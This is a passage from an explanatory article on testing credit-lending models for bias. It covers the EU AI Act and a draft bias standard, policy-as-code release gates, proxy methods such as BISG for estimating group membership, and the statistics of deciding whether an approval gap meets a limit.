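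Under the draft, a provider identifies the groups at risk, starting from the characteristics listed in the EU Charter of Fundamental Rights. It chooses and justifies a metric for each risk and sets its error tolerances before testing. It records all of this in a "bias profile" in the system's technical documentation. The provider must show that the system is acceptable, rather than presume it is until a test finds otherwise. The provider must also test the data and the system's output, but testing real-world outcomes is only recommended.

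Fixing tolerances before testing would prevent the lender from setting limits at or just above the current model's results, as it seems to have done for two of them. But the provider still chooses the metric and the limit. The official scope, in DIN's *Concepts, measures and requirements for managing bias in AI systems* (2026), includes bias "unwanted" by the provider and the company using the system "according to their specification". A lender that never specified similar approval rates could argue that a gap in those rates is not unwanted.

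Napolitano objects that the bias profile is shared only between providers and authorities, so refused applicants will not see it, and that most companies with high-risk systems assess themselves. On 27 November the European Ombudsman, the EU's complaints body, asked the Commission to be more open about how the EU's AI standards are drafted (*Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI*, 2026). In the meantime, a lender can borrow methods from the international document ISO/IEC TS 12791. As *Standardised bias?* notes, this is a technical specification, not a standard, so following it brings no presumption of compliance.

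The table shows how checks written before these changes can mislead.

| Source | Status in December 2026 | Older check | What is wrong with it now |
|---|---|---|---|
| SR 26-2 | In effect since 17 April, not enforceable in itself | Block any model without a validation in the past 12 months, "as regulators require" | The guidance sets no fixed interval. The rule may be sensible, but it is the bank's own |
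| Regulation B | Amended from 21 July | Approval gap within the limit, so "Regulation B: pass" | The regulation no longer covers disparate impact |
| Colorado | New law starts in January 2027 | Impact assessment complete under the 2024 Act | The state has replaced that Act with a disclosure law |
| EU AI Act, credit systems | Main duties start on 2 December 2027 | Apply high-risk duties from 2 August 2026 | The date has moved, and older systems may be exempt |
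| prEN 18283 | Draft | "Meets the EU bias standard" | The text can still change and brings no presumption |

The lender can handle this with a legal register that lists each duty's exact wording, the date it applies from, and who last checked it. For the AI Act, Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) marks the added and deleted words, so a lawyer can quickly see which entries need attention.

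### From legal text to a release decision

*Policy-as-code* means writing rules in a machine-readable form that software applies automatically. *Operationalizing Responsible AI in MLOps and ML Production* (Nirujan, Paudel and Ginde, 2026) reviews 44 studies of this and related methods. In one of them, Nweke and Yeng link each legal obligation to a control, each control to a check that software can run, and each check to the evidence it produces. The lender can do the same for Article 10, and can start well before December 2027.

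The legal text requires "appropriate measures" against bias. The lender turns part of this requirement into a control that blocks any new credit model from serving EU customers until someone outside the development team has reviewed its approval rates for both groups on an agreed set of test applications, and the gap is at most 10 points. Because this control covers the model's output and Article 10 is about data, the lender also has to turn its checks on the training data into controls.

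In pseudocode, the rule for the approval gap could look like this:

```
BLOCK the release unless PASS or EXCEPTION

PASS requires all of:
    legal register entry "AI Act, Art. 10" checked in the last 90 days
    a stored result for test "approval gap" on this model's hash
    result.test_data_hash = agreed_test_data.hash
    result.limit_set_on   < result.run_on
    result.approval_gap  <= 10 percentage points
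    result.reviewer is not one of the model's developers

EXCEPTION requires all of:
    a signed exception for this model's hash and this test
    signer = chief risk officer
    today <= exception.expiry_date
```

Because of the first line, the pipeline blocks the release if the test never ran or its result is missing. Engineers call this *failing closed*. A rule that read "block if the gap exceeds 10 points" would let through a version with no result.

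A *hash* is a short string of characters that software calculates from the contents of a file. Changing even one character of the file changes the hash, so the lender can compare hashes to confirm that the model it is about to release is the one it tested. Without this check, an engineer could test a model, fix a small bug and release the altered version under the same name.

The lender stores the hash in its *model registry*, the catalogue of numbered versions and their records. Some of the systems in the review by Nirujan and colleagues also combine the hashes of the data, scripts, settings and model into a single hash and store it in a shared ledger, where nobody can alter it unnoticed. A single lender may need no more than a log that the development team can't edit. In either case, the hash can show that a file has not changed, but not that the file was good to begin with.

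A *policy engine* is a separate program that evaluates rules of this kind. The pipeline sends it facts about a model as structured data, and the engine returns a decision to allow or deny the release. Open Policy Agent, a free engine that several of the reviewed studies use, has its own rule language, Rego. Because the rules are in a separate file, compliance staff can read and change a limit without rewriting the pipeline. But anyone who can edit that file can also let a failing model through, so a change to a rule needs as much review as a change to the model.

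Suppose version 8 of the model approves 61% of the test applications from group A and 50% of those from group B. The gap is 11 points, so the engine blocks the release. Engineers correct some income records and train version 9, which approves 60% and 52%. This version passes, and the registry stores the following record:

| Field | Entry for version 9 |
|---|---|
| Duty | AI Act, Article 10; wording last checked on 16 November 2026 by the compliance lawyer |
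| Model hash | 7c1e… |
| Test data | 10,000 applications, hash b204… |
| Result | 60% and 52%, gap of 8 points |
| Limit | 10 points, set on 2 March 2026, with the reasons attached |
| Reviewer | A named member of the validation team |
| Decision | Release permitted on 3 December 2026 |

The lender should keep the failed result for version 8 as well. If the records showed 15 failures followed by a narrow pass, a reviewer would want to know whether the engineers improved the model or just kept retraining until chance produced a lower figure.

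Some releases will need an exception. Under SR 26-2, for example, a bank with an urgent business need may use a model before validation is complete if it explains the model's limitations to those concerned and adds controls such as limits on use or closer monitoring. A useful exception covers one version, includes the reason and the extra controls, and expires on a fixed date. The person who signs it should have nothing to gain from an early release, so the lender's rule assigns this to the chief risk officer instead of the head of lending.

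### What justifies a limit of 0.05?

Hossain, Khan and colleagues (2026), in *Ethical and Explainable AI in Reusable MLOps Pipelines*, built a gate of this kind for models that predict heart disease, with sex as the protected characteristic. They keep the models in an MLflow registry and the gate's policy in a separate file. The pipeline blocks a release if either the demographic parity difference or the equalized odds difference exceeds 0.05 (5 percentage points). After release, it retrains the model if a drift statistic exceeds 0.20 over 30 days.

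On a dataset of 303 patients, their original model had a parity difference of 0.31 and an equalized odds difference of 0.00, so it failed. They then gave some training cases more weight than others. The parity difference fell to 0.04, the equalized odds difference rose to 0.03, and the model passed, though its accuracy fell from 88% to 86%.

Hossain and colleagues say they took the limits from earlier fairness research and piloted them, and they call them "pragmatic design choices". Their own audit before training used a limit of 0.10 for the parity difference. They don't connect the 0.05 limit to a particular harm, a legal duty or the size of chance fluctuations. Chance fluctuations matter a great deal here because the validation set was a fifth of the patients, about 60 people, of whom roughly 20 would have been women. Changing the prediction for one woman moves the parity difference by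 about 0.05, which is the entire limit.

The choice of measure is a larger problem. By the reported figures, the original model had the same error rates for men and women. If so, the gap in its predictions comes entirely from a difference in the proportions of men and women who are ill, and the formula for the selection rate implies that this difference is at least 31 points. Most doctors would want the predictions to reflect that difference. The gate rejected this model and accepted one with less equal error rates.

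The reported results also don't fit together. Nearly half the patients in this dataset have heart disease. If the rates of heart disease for men and women differ by 31 points or more, a model with 86% accuracy and almost equal error rates should have a parity difference close to 0.2, not 0.04. Either the figures describe different patients or at least one of them is wrong. The abstract gives a parity difference in production of at most 0.05, but the monitoring section gives 0.07 "without triggering alerts". The 30-day drift run was a simulation. A gate that only compares the number it receives with 0.05 would not detect any of these problems.

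The drift limit is just as hard to interpret without the sample sizes. The *Kolmogorov–Smirnov statistic* compares two sets of values, such as last year's and this month's incomes. It is the largest difference, at any income level, between the shares of people in each set who earn that much or less. Even if nothing has changed, the statistic will exceed 0.20 about one time in 20 when 60 new patients are compared with 180 earlier ones. For two sets of 10,000 loan applicants, chance alone rarely produces a value above 0.02.

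The limit could also miss a serious change in a smaller group. Group B makes up a fifth of the lender's applicants, so if incomes in group A stayed the same, the statistic for all applicants together could not exceed 0.20, however much incomes in group B changed. The pipeline would therefore not retrain.

The lender could start justifying its own limit by counting the people affected. Each percentage point of the approval gap corresponds to 20 applicants in group B every month, so the difference between a limit of 5 points and a limit of 10 is about 100 applicants a month. Whoever sets the limit should be able to defend its effect on those applicants.

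### What software can verify

The lender's rule can confirm a good deal without anyone's help, but each confirmation leaves a related question that only a person can answer.

| Software can verify that | A person has to judge whether |
|---|---|
| The test ran on this exact model | The test measures the harm that the law or the promise is about |
| The gap was at most 10 points | 10 points is a reasonable limit |
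| The test data match the agreed file | Those applications resemble next month's |
| Someone updated the legal register within 90 days | That person understood the law correctly |
| The reviewer is not one of the developers | The reviewer looked hard for problems and could have stopped the release |

Many of the systems that Nirujan and colleagues reviewed still depend on people to turn broad principles into rules or thresholds, so two companies can interpret the same principle differently and both pass every check. The rules also go out of date when regulations change. The lender's legal register and the written reasons for each limit therefore need effective challenge as much as the model does.

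### Alarms that reach nobody in particular

Besides release gates and hashes, the 44 studies describe audit logs, "model passports" that record where a model and its data came from, and monitors that run separately from the model so they don't slow it down. One system can quarantine or withdraw a model that breaks a fairness rule. Another applies stricter checks, including human approval, to higher-risk models.

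There is little evidence that all this works over time. Nirujan and colleagues found many designs, prototypes and controlled experiments but fewer studies that showed long-term use in production, though they give no exact count. When two of them independently judged which full papers to include, their agreement was low (a kappa of 0.28, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce). Another team might therefore have chosen somewhat different papers from the 44 they included.

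Studies of actual code suggest that the machinery isn't widely used. Foalem and colleagues, whose work is among the 44, examined 85 open-source projects that use libraries for fairness, privacy or explanation. Developers mostly logged ordinary technical information such as training metrics, and rarely kept fairness measures or results by subgroup. Zampetti and colleagues looked at 53,925 open-source projects and found far more use of simple experiment-tracking tools than of tools for monitoring drift or checking models after release. Companies' private systems may be better, but these findings make it unwise to assume so.

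Nirujan and colleagues identify a central gap between monitoring signals and accountable people. Data teams, model teams and compliance staff often watch different parts of the pipeline with different tools. An alarm about the approval gap could come from a broken data feed, a real change in who applies, or a fault in the model, so each team can reasonably think the problem belongs to another. When there are frequent alarms that nobody can act on, staff also start to ignore the monitors or switch them off. Human oversight received relatively little attention in the 44 studies, and few described a concrete way to assign responsibility.

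The lender can add the name it already has beside each requirement to the machine-readable rule, so that an alarm about the approval gap goes to the head of lending with the model version, the latest result and the legal duty attached. The alarm should stay open until that person records a decision and the reason for it. If they don't respond within a set time, the alarm should go to the chief risk officer.

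## Obtaining the group data that bias tests need

The lender can calculate its approval gap only if it knows which applicants belong to group B, and real lenders often don't know this. Many organisations never record group membership because nothing in their business requires it. Others ask, but many people don't answer. In some fields, the law restricts asking.

US credit law generally bars lenders from collecting applicants' race or ethnicity, except for mortgages, where another statute requires them to collect and report it (Xin, Hooker and Huang, 2026, *How Proxy Race Distorts Regression-Based Fairness Audits*). A bank can therefore measure racial gaps directly in its home loans but has to estimate them in its car loans. *Fairness Under Unawareness* (Chen, Kallus and colleagues, 2018) mentions an exception in Regulation B that lets lenders invite applicants to state their race voluntarily,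 if the applicants understand that the answer won't affect the decision and is used only to check compliance. The regulation has changed since then, so lenders should check the current wording before relying on this exception.

American lenders still have reasons to want the data. For *The Fair Lending Model* (2026), Black, Bogen and colleagues interviewed 35 engineers, lawyers, regulators and suppliers. Every interviewee at an institution covered by fair lending law described a dedicated fair-lending team. These teams test outcomes and check whether a model's inputs correlate strongly with a protected characteristic, and both tasks require group data. Black and colleagues add that the July change to Regulation B does not settle whether the Equal Credit Opportunity Act itself forbids disparate impact; courts have consistently found that it does.

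### What the EU's Article 4a allows

EU data protection law generally forbids organisations to process "special categories" of personal data, which include ethnicity, religion and health but not sex or age. Article 4a, added to the AI Act in July 2026, provides an exception for detecting and correcting bias. It covers providers of high-risk systems, companies that use them, and providers and users of other AI systems and models. The lender qualifies and can use the exception before December 2027, because the legislators wanted providers to be able to prepare.

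The processing must be "strictly necessary". The Commission had proposed "necessary", but Parliament and the Council raised the standard, according to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026). The lender must show that other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, would not be enough, and record why. It must also replace names with codes where it can, control and document access, and keep the data from other parties.

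Finally, the lender must delete the data once it has corrected the bias or the retention period ends, whichever comes first. This rule suits a single audit better than monthly monitoring. The lender can keep each month's totals by group and delete the individual records, but then it can't break down past months' data in new ways.

### Asking people, or finding an existing record

With *voluntary self-report*, the lender adds an optional question to the application and stores the answers where neither the model nor the loan officers can see them. Few labels will be wrong, and the main error comes from people who don't answer. Suppose 60% of group A answers, whether approved or refused, but in group B 60% of approved applicants answer and only 45% of refused ones do. The lender would count 612 approvals among 1,053 people in group B, a rate of 58.1%, and its 9-point gap in approval rates would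 appear to be 1.9 points.

Asking before the decision helps, although people who expect a refusal may still be warier of answering. The lender can also compare approval rates between people who answered and people who didn't. In this example the rates are 59.7% and 56.1%, so a modest difference does not rule out a large error in the measured gap between groups.

The lender could instead *link records*, which means matching its applicants to a source that already lists their group. Elzayn, Black and colleagues (2023), in *Estimating and Implementing Conventional Fairness Metrics With Probabilistic Protected Features*, name public administrative data as one such source and use voter data from six southern US states where voters report their own race. Linking to voter data misses applicants who aren't registered and produces false matches for common names. It also uses the data in a way that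 people didn't expect when they registered to vote.

A third approach is to *survey a sample*. The lender draws 1,500 of the month's applicants at random and follows up until most have replied. It can put more effort into reaching each person, and it holds sensitive data on far fewer people. But only about 300 of them will be from group B, so even with full response the margin of error is about 6 points. A measured gap of 9 points could reflect a true gap of anywhere from 3 to 15. A small sample is more useful for checking a cheaper method that covers everyone.

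### Estimating group from surname and address

The usual cheap method in the United States is *Bayesian Improved Surname Geocoding*, or BISG. It is a *proxy* method, meaning that it estimates a person's group from other information. It starts with the share of people with a given surname who belong to each group, taken from census tables, and adjusts that share for where the person lives:

chance of B = P(B | surname) × P(area | B) ÷ the sum of the same product for every group

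Suppose 30% of people with an applicant's surname belong to group B and the other 70% belong to group A. Her neighbourhood is home to 4 in every 10,000 members of group B and 1 in every 10,000 members of group A. Multiplying the surname and neighbourhood figures for each group gives 0.3 × 4 = 1.2 for B and 0.7 × 1 = 0.7 for A, so her chance of belonging to group B is 1.2 ÷ (1.2 + 0.7), or 63%.

The formula assumes that, within a group, surname and address are unrelated. McCartan, Fisher and colleagues (2023), in *Estimating Racial Disparities When Race is Not Observed*, give a counterexample: an Asian American called Gupta is more likely than other Asian Americans to live in the eastern US and to have a high income. The method also works worse for some groups than for others. Black and White Americans share many surnames, largely as a legacy of slavery, as Greenwald, Howell and colleagues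 (2023) point out in *Regulatory Arbitrage or Random Errors?*

Standard BISG needs a census table of surnames by race, which many countries don't have. *ℓBISG* (2026) describes a version of BISG that needs only lists of names typical of each group. This version did as well as standard BISG on voter files from Florida and North Carolina, and the paper also applies it to religious sects in Lebanon.

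### What labelling errors do to the gap

Suppose the lender labels each applicant with the likelier group. Of those it labels B, 80% truly belong to B, and of those it labels A, 95% truly belong to A. The approval rates it sees are mixtures:

labelled A: 0.95 × 60% + 0.05 × 51% = 59.55%

labelled B: 0.80 × 51% + 0.20 × 60% = 52.8%

The 9-point gap appears as 6.75 points. In general, the apparent gap is the true gap multiplied by one less than the sum of the two accuracies, which here is 0.95 + 0.80 − 1 = 0.75. A true gap of 12 points would appear as 9 and pass the lender's test. To enforce its 10-point limit with these labels, the lender would have to cap the apparent gap at 7.5 points.

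This calculation assumes that labelling errors are unrelated to approval within each group, so that mislabelled people in group A are approved 60% of the time, like the rest of their group. That is doubtful when the labels are based on addresses. With these accuracies and the lender's 10,000 applicants, 400 people in each group get the wrong label. The 400 from group B probably live in mostly-A neighbourhoods, and the 400 from group A in mostly-B ones. If the mostly-A neighbourhoods are richer, perhaps 66% of the mislabelled B applicants get loans, compared with perhaps 45% of the mislabelled A applicants. The lender would then see approval rates of 61.05% for A and 46.8% for B, a gap of 14.25 points. The true gap is still 9 points, so the labelling errors now exaggerate it and set off a false alarm.

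In an extreme example from Chen and colleagues, all 100 people in a rich neighbourhood get loans, and 70 of them belong to group A. All 100 in a poor neighbourhood are refused, and 70 of them belong to group B. The true gap in approval rates is 40 percentage points, but labelling everyone as their neighbourhood's majority group makes it 100. Chen and colleagues also estimated race from address alone for about 17 million US mortgage applications from 2011 and 2012, and compared the results with self-reported race. Labelling applicants by estimated race overstated the gaps between White applicants and Black or Hispanic ones. Raising the probability required to assign a label from 50% to 90% generally made the overstatement worse and increased the share of applicants with no label from 6.5% to 63%.

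Xin and colleagues separated the two effects in data on 1.85 million North Carolina voters, whose race they predicted from first names, surnames and addresses. Of the people labelled Black, 73.9% reported being Black, and of those labelled White, 86.1% reported being White. At those accuracies, the lender's 9-point gap would shrink to about 5.4 points if errors were unrelated to approval. The researchers assigned each voter the average car-insurance premium for their age, sex and postcode. Using self-reported race, Black voters' premiums were $2.66 a month higher than White voters'. If the errors had only mixed the groups, the measured gap would have fallen to $1.71. Instead it was $3.42, because the errors were also related to neighbourhood patterns that affect premiums.

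In small-business lending, by contrast, BISG understated the racial gap in approvals. Greenwald and colleagues studied about 12,000 applicants to the online marketplace Lendio. The gap in approval rates between Black and other applicants was 1.3 percentage points when they inferred race with BISG and 2.3 points when they classified it from LinkedIn photographs. One possible reason is a form of Goodhart's law. If a regulator measures the gap with BISG, a lender can narrow the measured gap by approving more people whose names and addresses suggest they are Black, whether or not they are. The results fit this explanation, but they don't show that lenders did this deliberately.

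### Correcting the estimate

One response is to report a range. *Assessing Algorithmic Fairness with Unobserved Protected Class Using Data Combination* (Kallus, Mao and Zhou, 2019) shows that proxy data alone generally can't determine the exact size of a gap. If the lender knows the observed 6.75-point gap and both accuracies but assumes nothing about whom it mislabelled, the true gap could be anywhere from 32 points against group B to 18 points in group B's favour.

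A narrower estimate of the gap between groups requires an assumption. The common *weighting* method counts an applicant with a 63% chance of belonging to group B as 0.63 of a person in B and 0.37 of a person in A. This avoids assigning each applicant to a single group, but it understates the gap if people with the same name and address fare differently by race. McCartan and colleagues instead assume that surname makes no difference to the outcome among people of the same race in the same place.

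To see how this helps, take one neighbourhood with two equally common surnames. People with the first have a 90% chance of belonging to B, and people with the second have a 10% chance. The lender approves 51.9% of the first and 59.1% of the second. If surname matters only through group, then:

0.9b + 0.1a = 51.9

0.1b + 0.9a = 59.1

The solution is b = 51 and a = 60, which gives the true gap of 9 points. Weighting would give a gap of 5.8 points. The assumption fails if someone discriminates by name, or if a surname indicates a richer or poorer subgroup, as in the Gupta example.

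McCartan and colleagues tested their method, BIRDiE, on North Carolina voters. The true gap in Democratic registration between Black and White voters was 54.6 points. Weighting produced an estimate of 24.1 points, and BIRDiE produced an estimate of 48.5.

Fisher, Lesnik and Schäfer (2025) studied lending in *Principled Frequentist Estimation of Racial Disparity in Credit Approval under Unobserved Race*, using 54,248 mortgage applications from Los Angeles. They replaced weighting with a regression based on the same idea. They also adjusted the population figures for income, since Hispanic people make up 45% of the area's residents but only 17% of its applicants. The typical error in the ratio of Black to White approval rates fell from 10.6 points to 2.2. The test favoured their method because mortgage data contain no surnames, so the researchers, who work for the company Stratyfy, generated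 names that satisfied their own assumption. In a separate simulation, they let living in one area affect approval directly, and the regression did worse than the simpler methods once that effect reached about 30 points.

Under certain conditions, the true gap lies between the weighting estimate and the regression estimate. Elzayn and colleagues check whether those conditions hold by using a small surveyed sample with true group labels. With race known for 1,500 of 150,000 voters, their ranges contained the true gap in all six states, allowing for sampling error, and were on average 3.8 times narrower than those from Kallus and colleagues' method. For the lender, using a survey this way is better than calculating the gap from 300 people.

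Using a more accurate proxy for group membership may improve disparity estimates less than expected. *Observing Context Improves Disparity Estimation when Race is Unobserved* (2024) cites earlier work that found only a weak relationship between a proxy's accuracy and the accuracy of the resulting disparity estimate. A few errors concentrated among refused applicants can distort the estimate more than many random errors.

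### Counting groups without seeing individuals

A third party can keep the lender from learning any applicant's group. In the simplest arrangement, a trusted intermediary asks applicants for their group, receives the lender's decisions under code numbers, and returns only totals, but the intermediary itself holds the sensitive data.

*Secret sharing* removes the need for that file. An applicant's device codes group B as 1 and group A as 0, then splits the code into two random-looking numbers that add up to it. For someone in group B, it might send 37 to the lender and −36 to the third party. Each side adds up its numbers for all approved applicants, and the sum of the two totals is the number of approvals in group B. Real systems use arithmetic that wraps around at a very large number, so that neither share alone reveals the group. The two sides must not pool individual shares, and they should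 withhold totals for very small groups, because a total for one person reveals that person's group.

Neither arrangement fixes non-response, and both prevent the lender from inspecting odd records. Article 4a also forbids other parties to access the data, which seems to rule out giving an ethnicity file to an intermediary. The lender's lawyers would need to determine whether it also rules out splitting the data into shares that neither side can read.

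| Method | Main error | Cost | Privacy risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Voluntary self-report | Non-response linked to approval | Low | High, since the lender holds many people's group |
| Linked records | Missing people and false matches | Moderate | High, and people don't expect it |
| Surveyed sample | About 6 points either way with 1,500 people, plus non-response | High per person | Limited to the sample |
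| BISG | Can shrink or exaggerate the gap | Low | Moderate, since it guesses everyone's group without asking |
| Third-party computation | Non-response, and errors nobody can inspect | High | Low if the parties don't collude |

### Small and overlapping groups

Proxies are weakest for the smallest groups. In Xin and colleagues' data, only 20% of the people labelled "Others" belonged in that category. Fisher and colleagues had just 108 American Indian and Alaska Native applicants, too few for a useful estimate, so they merged them with multiracial applicants. Merging gives a more stable estimate, but it can hide a high refusal rate in one of the groups.

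Overlaps make this worse. If the lender guesses both ethnicity and religion, and its labels are right 80% and 90% of the time, both will be right for only about 72% of people if the errors are independent. For such groups the lender needs people's own answers, collected over many months, and it should also read individual complaints. (Sample sizes are part of testing before release.)

### Whether collecting the data is itself a danger

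The strongest reason not to collect the data is that a list of customers by ethnicity or religion can leak, and a later manager or government can use it against them. Applicants who are asked for this information may also reasonably suspect that their answer affects the decision. Legislators restricted such questions in credit applications partly to prevent direct discrimination.

One argument for collecting group data is that not asking for it protects people less than it appears to. A lender that has names and addresses can already guess race fairly well, so it can discriminate without asking, and nobody can measure the result. Another argument is that safeguards such as separate storage and early deletion reduce the risk of asking. But a guess is often wrong and can be denied, which is not true of a recorded answer, and safeguards last only as long as the organisation maintains them. The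 person who answers also bears the risk, while the benefit goes mostly to the group.

Better data can also change who gets loans. Greenwald and colleagues estimate that if regulators replaced BISG with actual race, more loans would go to Black borrowers, but lending would also shift towards richer and better-educated areas.

These are reasons to collect less data rather than none. In the EU, the lender could ask a random sample of applicants, store the answers separately from its lending systems, and delete them once it has the totals. For American car loans, it could run BISG on all applicants, check the results against a small voluntary sample, and report the approval gap as a range. If the range runs from 7 to 13 points, the lender does not know whether it has met its 10-point limit, so the release gate should not record a pass.

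## Testing for bias before release

Even if the lender knew every applicant's group, its approval gap would still be an estimate, because a test covers only some of the people the model will decide about. The result also depends on choices made by whoever runs the test. The lender can keep both problems under control in six steps:

1. Write down the measures, groups and limits before anyone sees a result.
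2. Choose test applications that resemble those of future customers and that nobody used to build the model.
3. Measure the gaps overall and in smaller subgroups.
4. Report the uncertainty of every figure.
5. Compare the model with alternatives of similar accuracy.
6. After any correction, repeat the whole test on fresh applications.

### Fixing the test in advance

The same model can get very different fairness scores under different evaluations. *One Model Many Scores* (2023) changed only how finished models were evaluated. For 94.5% of them, the equalized odds difference, which runs from 0 to 1, varied by at least 0.9. The lender has similar choices to make, such as whether to count people who withdrew their applications. Anyone who makes these choices after seeing the results can pick a combination that passes. *D-Hacking* (Black, Gillis and Hall, 2024) therefore recommends that developers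 register their planned fairness tests beforehand and document every analysis they run.

The test applications must be new to the model, because a rule that only memorises past applicants would be useless for new ones. Laufer, Raghavan and Barocas (2024) point out in *What Constitutes a Less Discriminatory Algorithm?* that a rule can be perfectly accurate on one set of past applicants and have no gap between groups on another simply by memorising both.

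The applications should also come from people like those the model will assess. The most recent applications are usually the best guide to next month's, but a lender about to expand into a new region needs applications from there. Black, Gillis and Hall trained models to reduce the gap between groups in mortgage data from one area of Boston, then tested them on data from another. The gap for a simple logistic regression model was 8.7 points in the first area and 30.6 in the second.

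### Why a single figure is not enough

The lender's 9-point gap comes from 8,000 applications in group A and 2,000 in group B. Its standard error is:

√(0.60 × 0.40 ÷ 8,000 + 0.51 × 0.49 ÷ 2,000) = 1.24 percentage points

The 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors on each side of the estimate, from about 6.6 to 11.4 points. The limit of 10 lies inside it, so the test neither shows a breach nor rules one out. A gate that only compares the measured gap of 9 points with the limit would record a pass. It would also pass a model with a true gap of 11 points about one time in five.

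To account for the uncertainty, the lender can either block a model only if there is strong evidence of a breach, or release it only if there is strong evidence of compliance. Both rules use a one-sided 95% bound, which lies 1.645 standard errors from the measured gap.

| Rule | Condition | Result at 9 points | Largest measured gap that passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Block only on proof of a breach | Block if the lower bound is above 10 | Bound is about 7, so release | About 12 points |
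| Release only on proof of compliance | Release if the upper bound is at most 10 | Bound is about 11, so no release | About 8 points |

The automatic gate released version 9 of the lender's model with a gap of 8 points. That version would narrowly fail the stricter rule, because the upper bound on its gap was 10.05 points if its 10,000 test applications had the usual mix of groups.

*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) explains that the auditor's starting presumption determines who bears the burden of proof. An auditor who presumes that a system complies has to find enough evidence to show otherwise, whereas if the auditor presumes that it doesn't, the company has to provide the evidence. Presuming compliance gives a company a reason to test the system on as few people as possible, since small samples rarely provide enough evidence to show a violation.

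The method in *Empirical Likelihood-Based Fairness Auditing* (2026) has this weakness because it issues a "certificate of fairness" whenever the data are consistent with zero disparity. The branch that failed the four-fifths rule on 50 applicants would probably get a certificate despite its 20-point gap. With the lender's 10,000 applicants, a model with a 3-point gap would fail, even though that gap is well within the limit.

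*Fairness Testing for Algorithmic Pricing* (2026) instead requires the company to show that the gap lies within a stated tolerance. It adds a third verdict, "Insufficient Information", for an interval that lies partly inside the tolerance and partly outside it. This approach suits the lender, which controls both the model and the amount of data, and fits the burden of proof in the draft European bias standard. The verdict on the current model would be "Insufficient Information".

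Proving compliance can take a lot of data. If the approval rates stay at 60% and 51%, the lender needs roughly 33,500 applications from group A and 8,400 from group B to bring the upper bound down to 10 points, which would take more than four months to collect. Even with that much data, a model with a true gap of 9 points would have only a 50% chance of passing, because half of all samples would show a larger gap. For an 80% chance, the lender would need about 77,000 and 19,000 applications, or nearly ten months' worth. However many applications it had from group A, it would still need about 6,800 from group B for even a 50% chance.

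Reducing the gap is quicker. A model with a true gap of 7 points would pass the bias test nearly 80% of the time if it were tested on one month's data.

### Testing subgroups

Group B's overall approval rate can hide a much lower rate for a subgroup, such as women over 60. If the test data include 200 of these women, the 95% confidence interval for the gap between their approval rate and group A's extends about 7 percentage points either way. With a measured gap of 9 points, the true gap could plausibly be anywhere from 2 to 16 points. A test for any difference would have at least an 80% chance of detecting the gap only if it were about 10 points or more.

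Error rates are even less certain, because the true positive rate is calculated only from people who would repay. If 120 of the 200 would repay, the margin of error is about 8 points. Even for group B as a whole, the 5-point gap in true positive rates has a confidence interval of about 2.3 to 7.7 points, so the lender hasn't shown that the gap is within its 5-point limit.

*Size-adaptive Hypothesis Testing for Fairness* (Ferrara, Cozzi and colleagues, 2025) calculates how large a group must be for a test to detect that a model disadvantages it. If a model refuses half of all applicants, it must refuse at least nine people in a group of ten for the result to be statistically significant. If it refuses 90% of all applicants, the result cannot be significant for a group smaller than about 35, even if the model refuses everyone in it.

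They propose a standard large-sample interval when each group has at least 30 favourable and 30 unfavourable decisions. For smaller numbers, they use a Bayesian method that starts with a deliberately vague assumption about the approval rates and updates it with the observed counts. They tried both on 20 random divisions of the COMPAS data into training and test sets. For one small group, a fixed limit of 10 points found a violation in roughly half the divisions, while their method did not find one in any division. Not finding a violation is not evidence of fairness.

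*KAISEN* (Roy, Girmachew and Chavan, 2026) similarly argues that a clean audit may mean that there is no disparity, that the auditors looked at the wrong features, or that the subgroup was too small. The lender should therefore publish the smallest gap that each subgroup test could reliably have detected.

Testing many subgroups creates the opposite problem, false alarms. If the lender runs 20 independent tests, each with a 5% chance of a false alarm, the chance of at least one is 64%. A stricter significance level for each test reduces this risk but makes real gaps harder to find. *Fairness Hacking* (2023) describes how people can exploit multiple testing by reporting only the groups that support their case. Listing the subgroups in advance and publishing every result makes such selective reporting harder.

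Comparing two versions of the same application can reveal smaller effects, because the applicant's other circumstances stay the same. *Hidden in the Reasons* (2026) did this with four language models that assessed real mortgage applications, changing the neighbourhood from a mostly White one to a mostly minority one. Llama-3.1-8B refused 54.7% of the New York applications when the neighbourhood was Hispanic and 34.0% when it was White. Mistral-7B refused 46.8% of the Georgia applications when the neighbourhood was Black and 45.5% when it was White. This 1.3-point difference was statistically significant but would be well within most limits. Some combinations of state and group had too few cases for a firm conclusion, such as Black neighbourhoods in California, with 44 applications.

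### Looking for a less discriminatory model

Another model might be just as accurate as the lender's candidate model and have a smaller gap. Lawyers call this a *less discriminatory alternative*, and in an American disparate-impact case a claimant can win by showing that one exists. Since the July change to Regulation B, this argument matters most for home loans and under state laws, but searching for such a model is useful whatever the law requires.

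Such alternatives exist because training involves chance. Engineers can train the same type of model on a slightly different sample and get a version that is equally accurate but approves different people. Black, Koepke and colleagues (2024) argue in *Less Discriminatory Algorithms* that when a system has a disparate impact, an equally good model with less disparate impact almost always exists.

The example's figures give a lender little basis for arguing that accuracy requires the gap. A perfect model would approve 70% of group A and 60% of group B. If it equalised the rates by also approving 200 people in group B who would default, it would still classify 98% of applicants correctly. The real model classifies only 81.4% correctly, so a model with a smaller gap could be at least as accurate. Laufer and colleagues prove the general version of this result. They also show that finding the best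 alternative can take an impractical amount of computing, while getting close to it is much easier. Neither result guarantees that ordinary training will find a model with no gap.

Lenders vary widely in how hard they search for less discriminatory models. Most of the people Black and colleagues interviewed about US lending described removing one feature at a time and retraining. A few described building thousands of candidates and choosing the fairest of those that performed within 1–2% of the best. Some modelling teams refused to accept any loss of performance. One interviewee thought this inconsistent, since lenders let a model's performance fall by 2.5% or 5% through drift before they retrain it. *Operationalizing the Search for Less Discriminatory Alternatives in Fair Lending* (Gillis, Meursault and Ustun, 2024) offers a more systematic method, which minimises the disparity while keeping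 error rates within fixed limits.

A lender could keep retraining indefinitely, so it needs a rule for when to stop. *Statistical Guarantees in the Search for Less Discriminatory Algorithms* (Hays, Laufer and colleagues, 2025) proposes stopping when the expected benefit of one more model is worth less than its cost. The method calculates an upper bound on that benefit from the chance that the next model will beat the best so far and how much better it could be. The benefit shrinks as the lender trains more models. In a simplified example, after 60 random models, the next one has a 1 in 61 chance of being the best yet. If a new best model typically narrows the gap by 1 point, the expected gain from training one more is less than 0.02 points.

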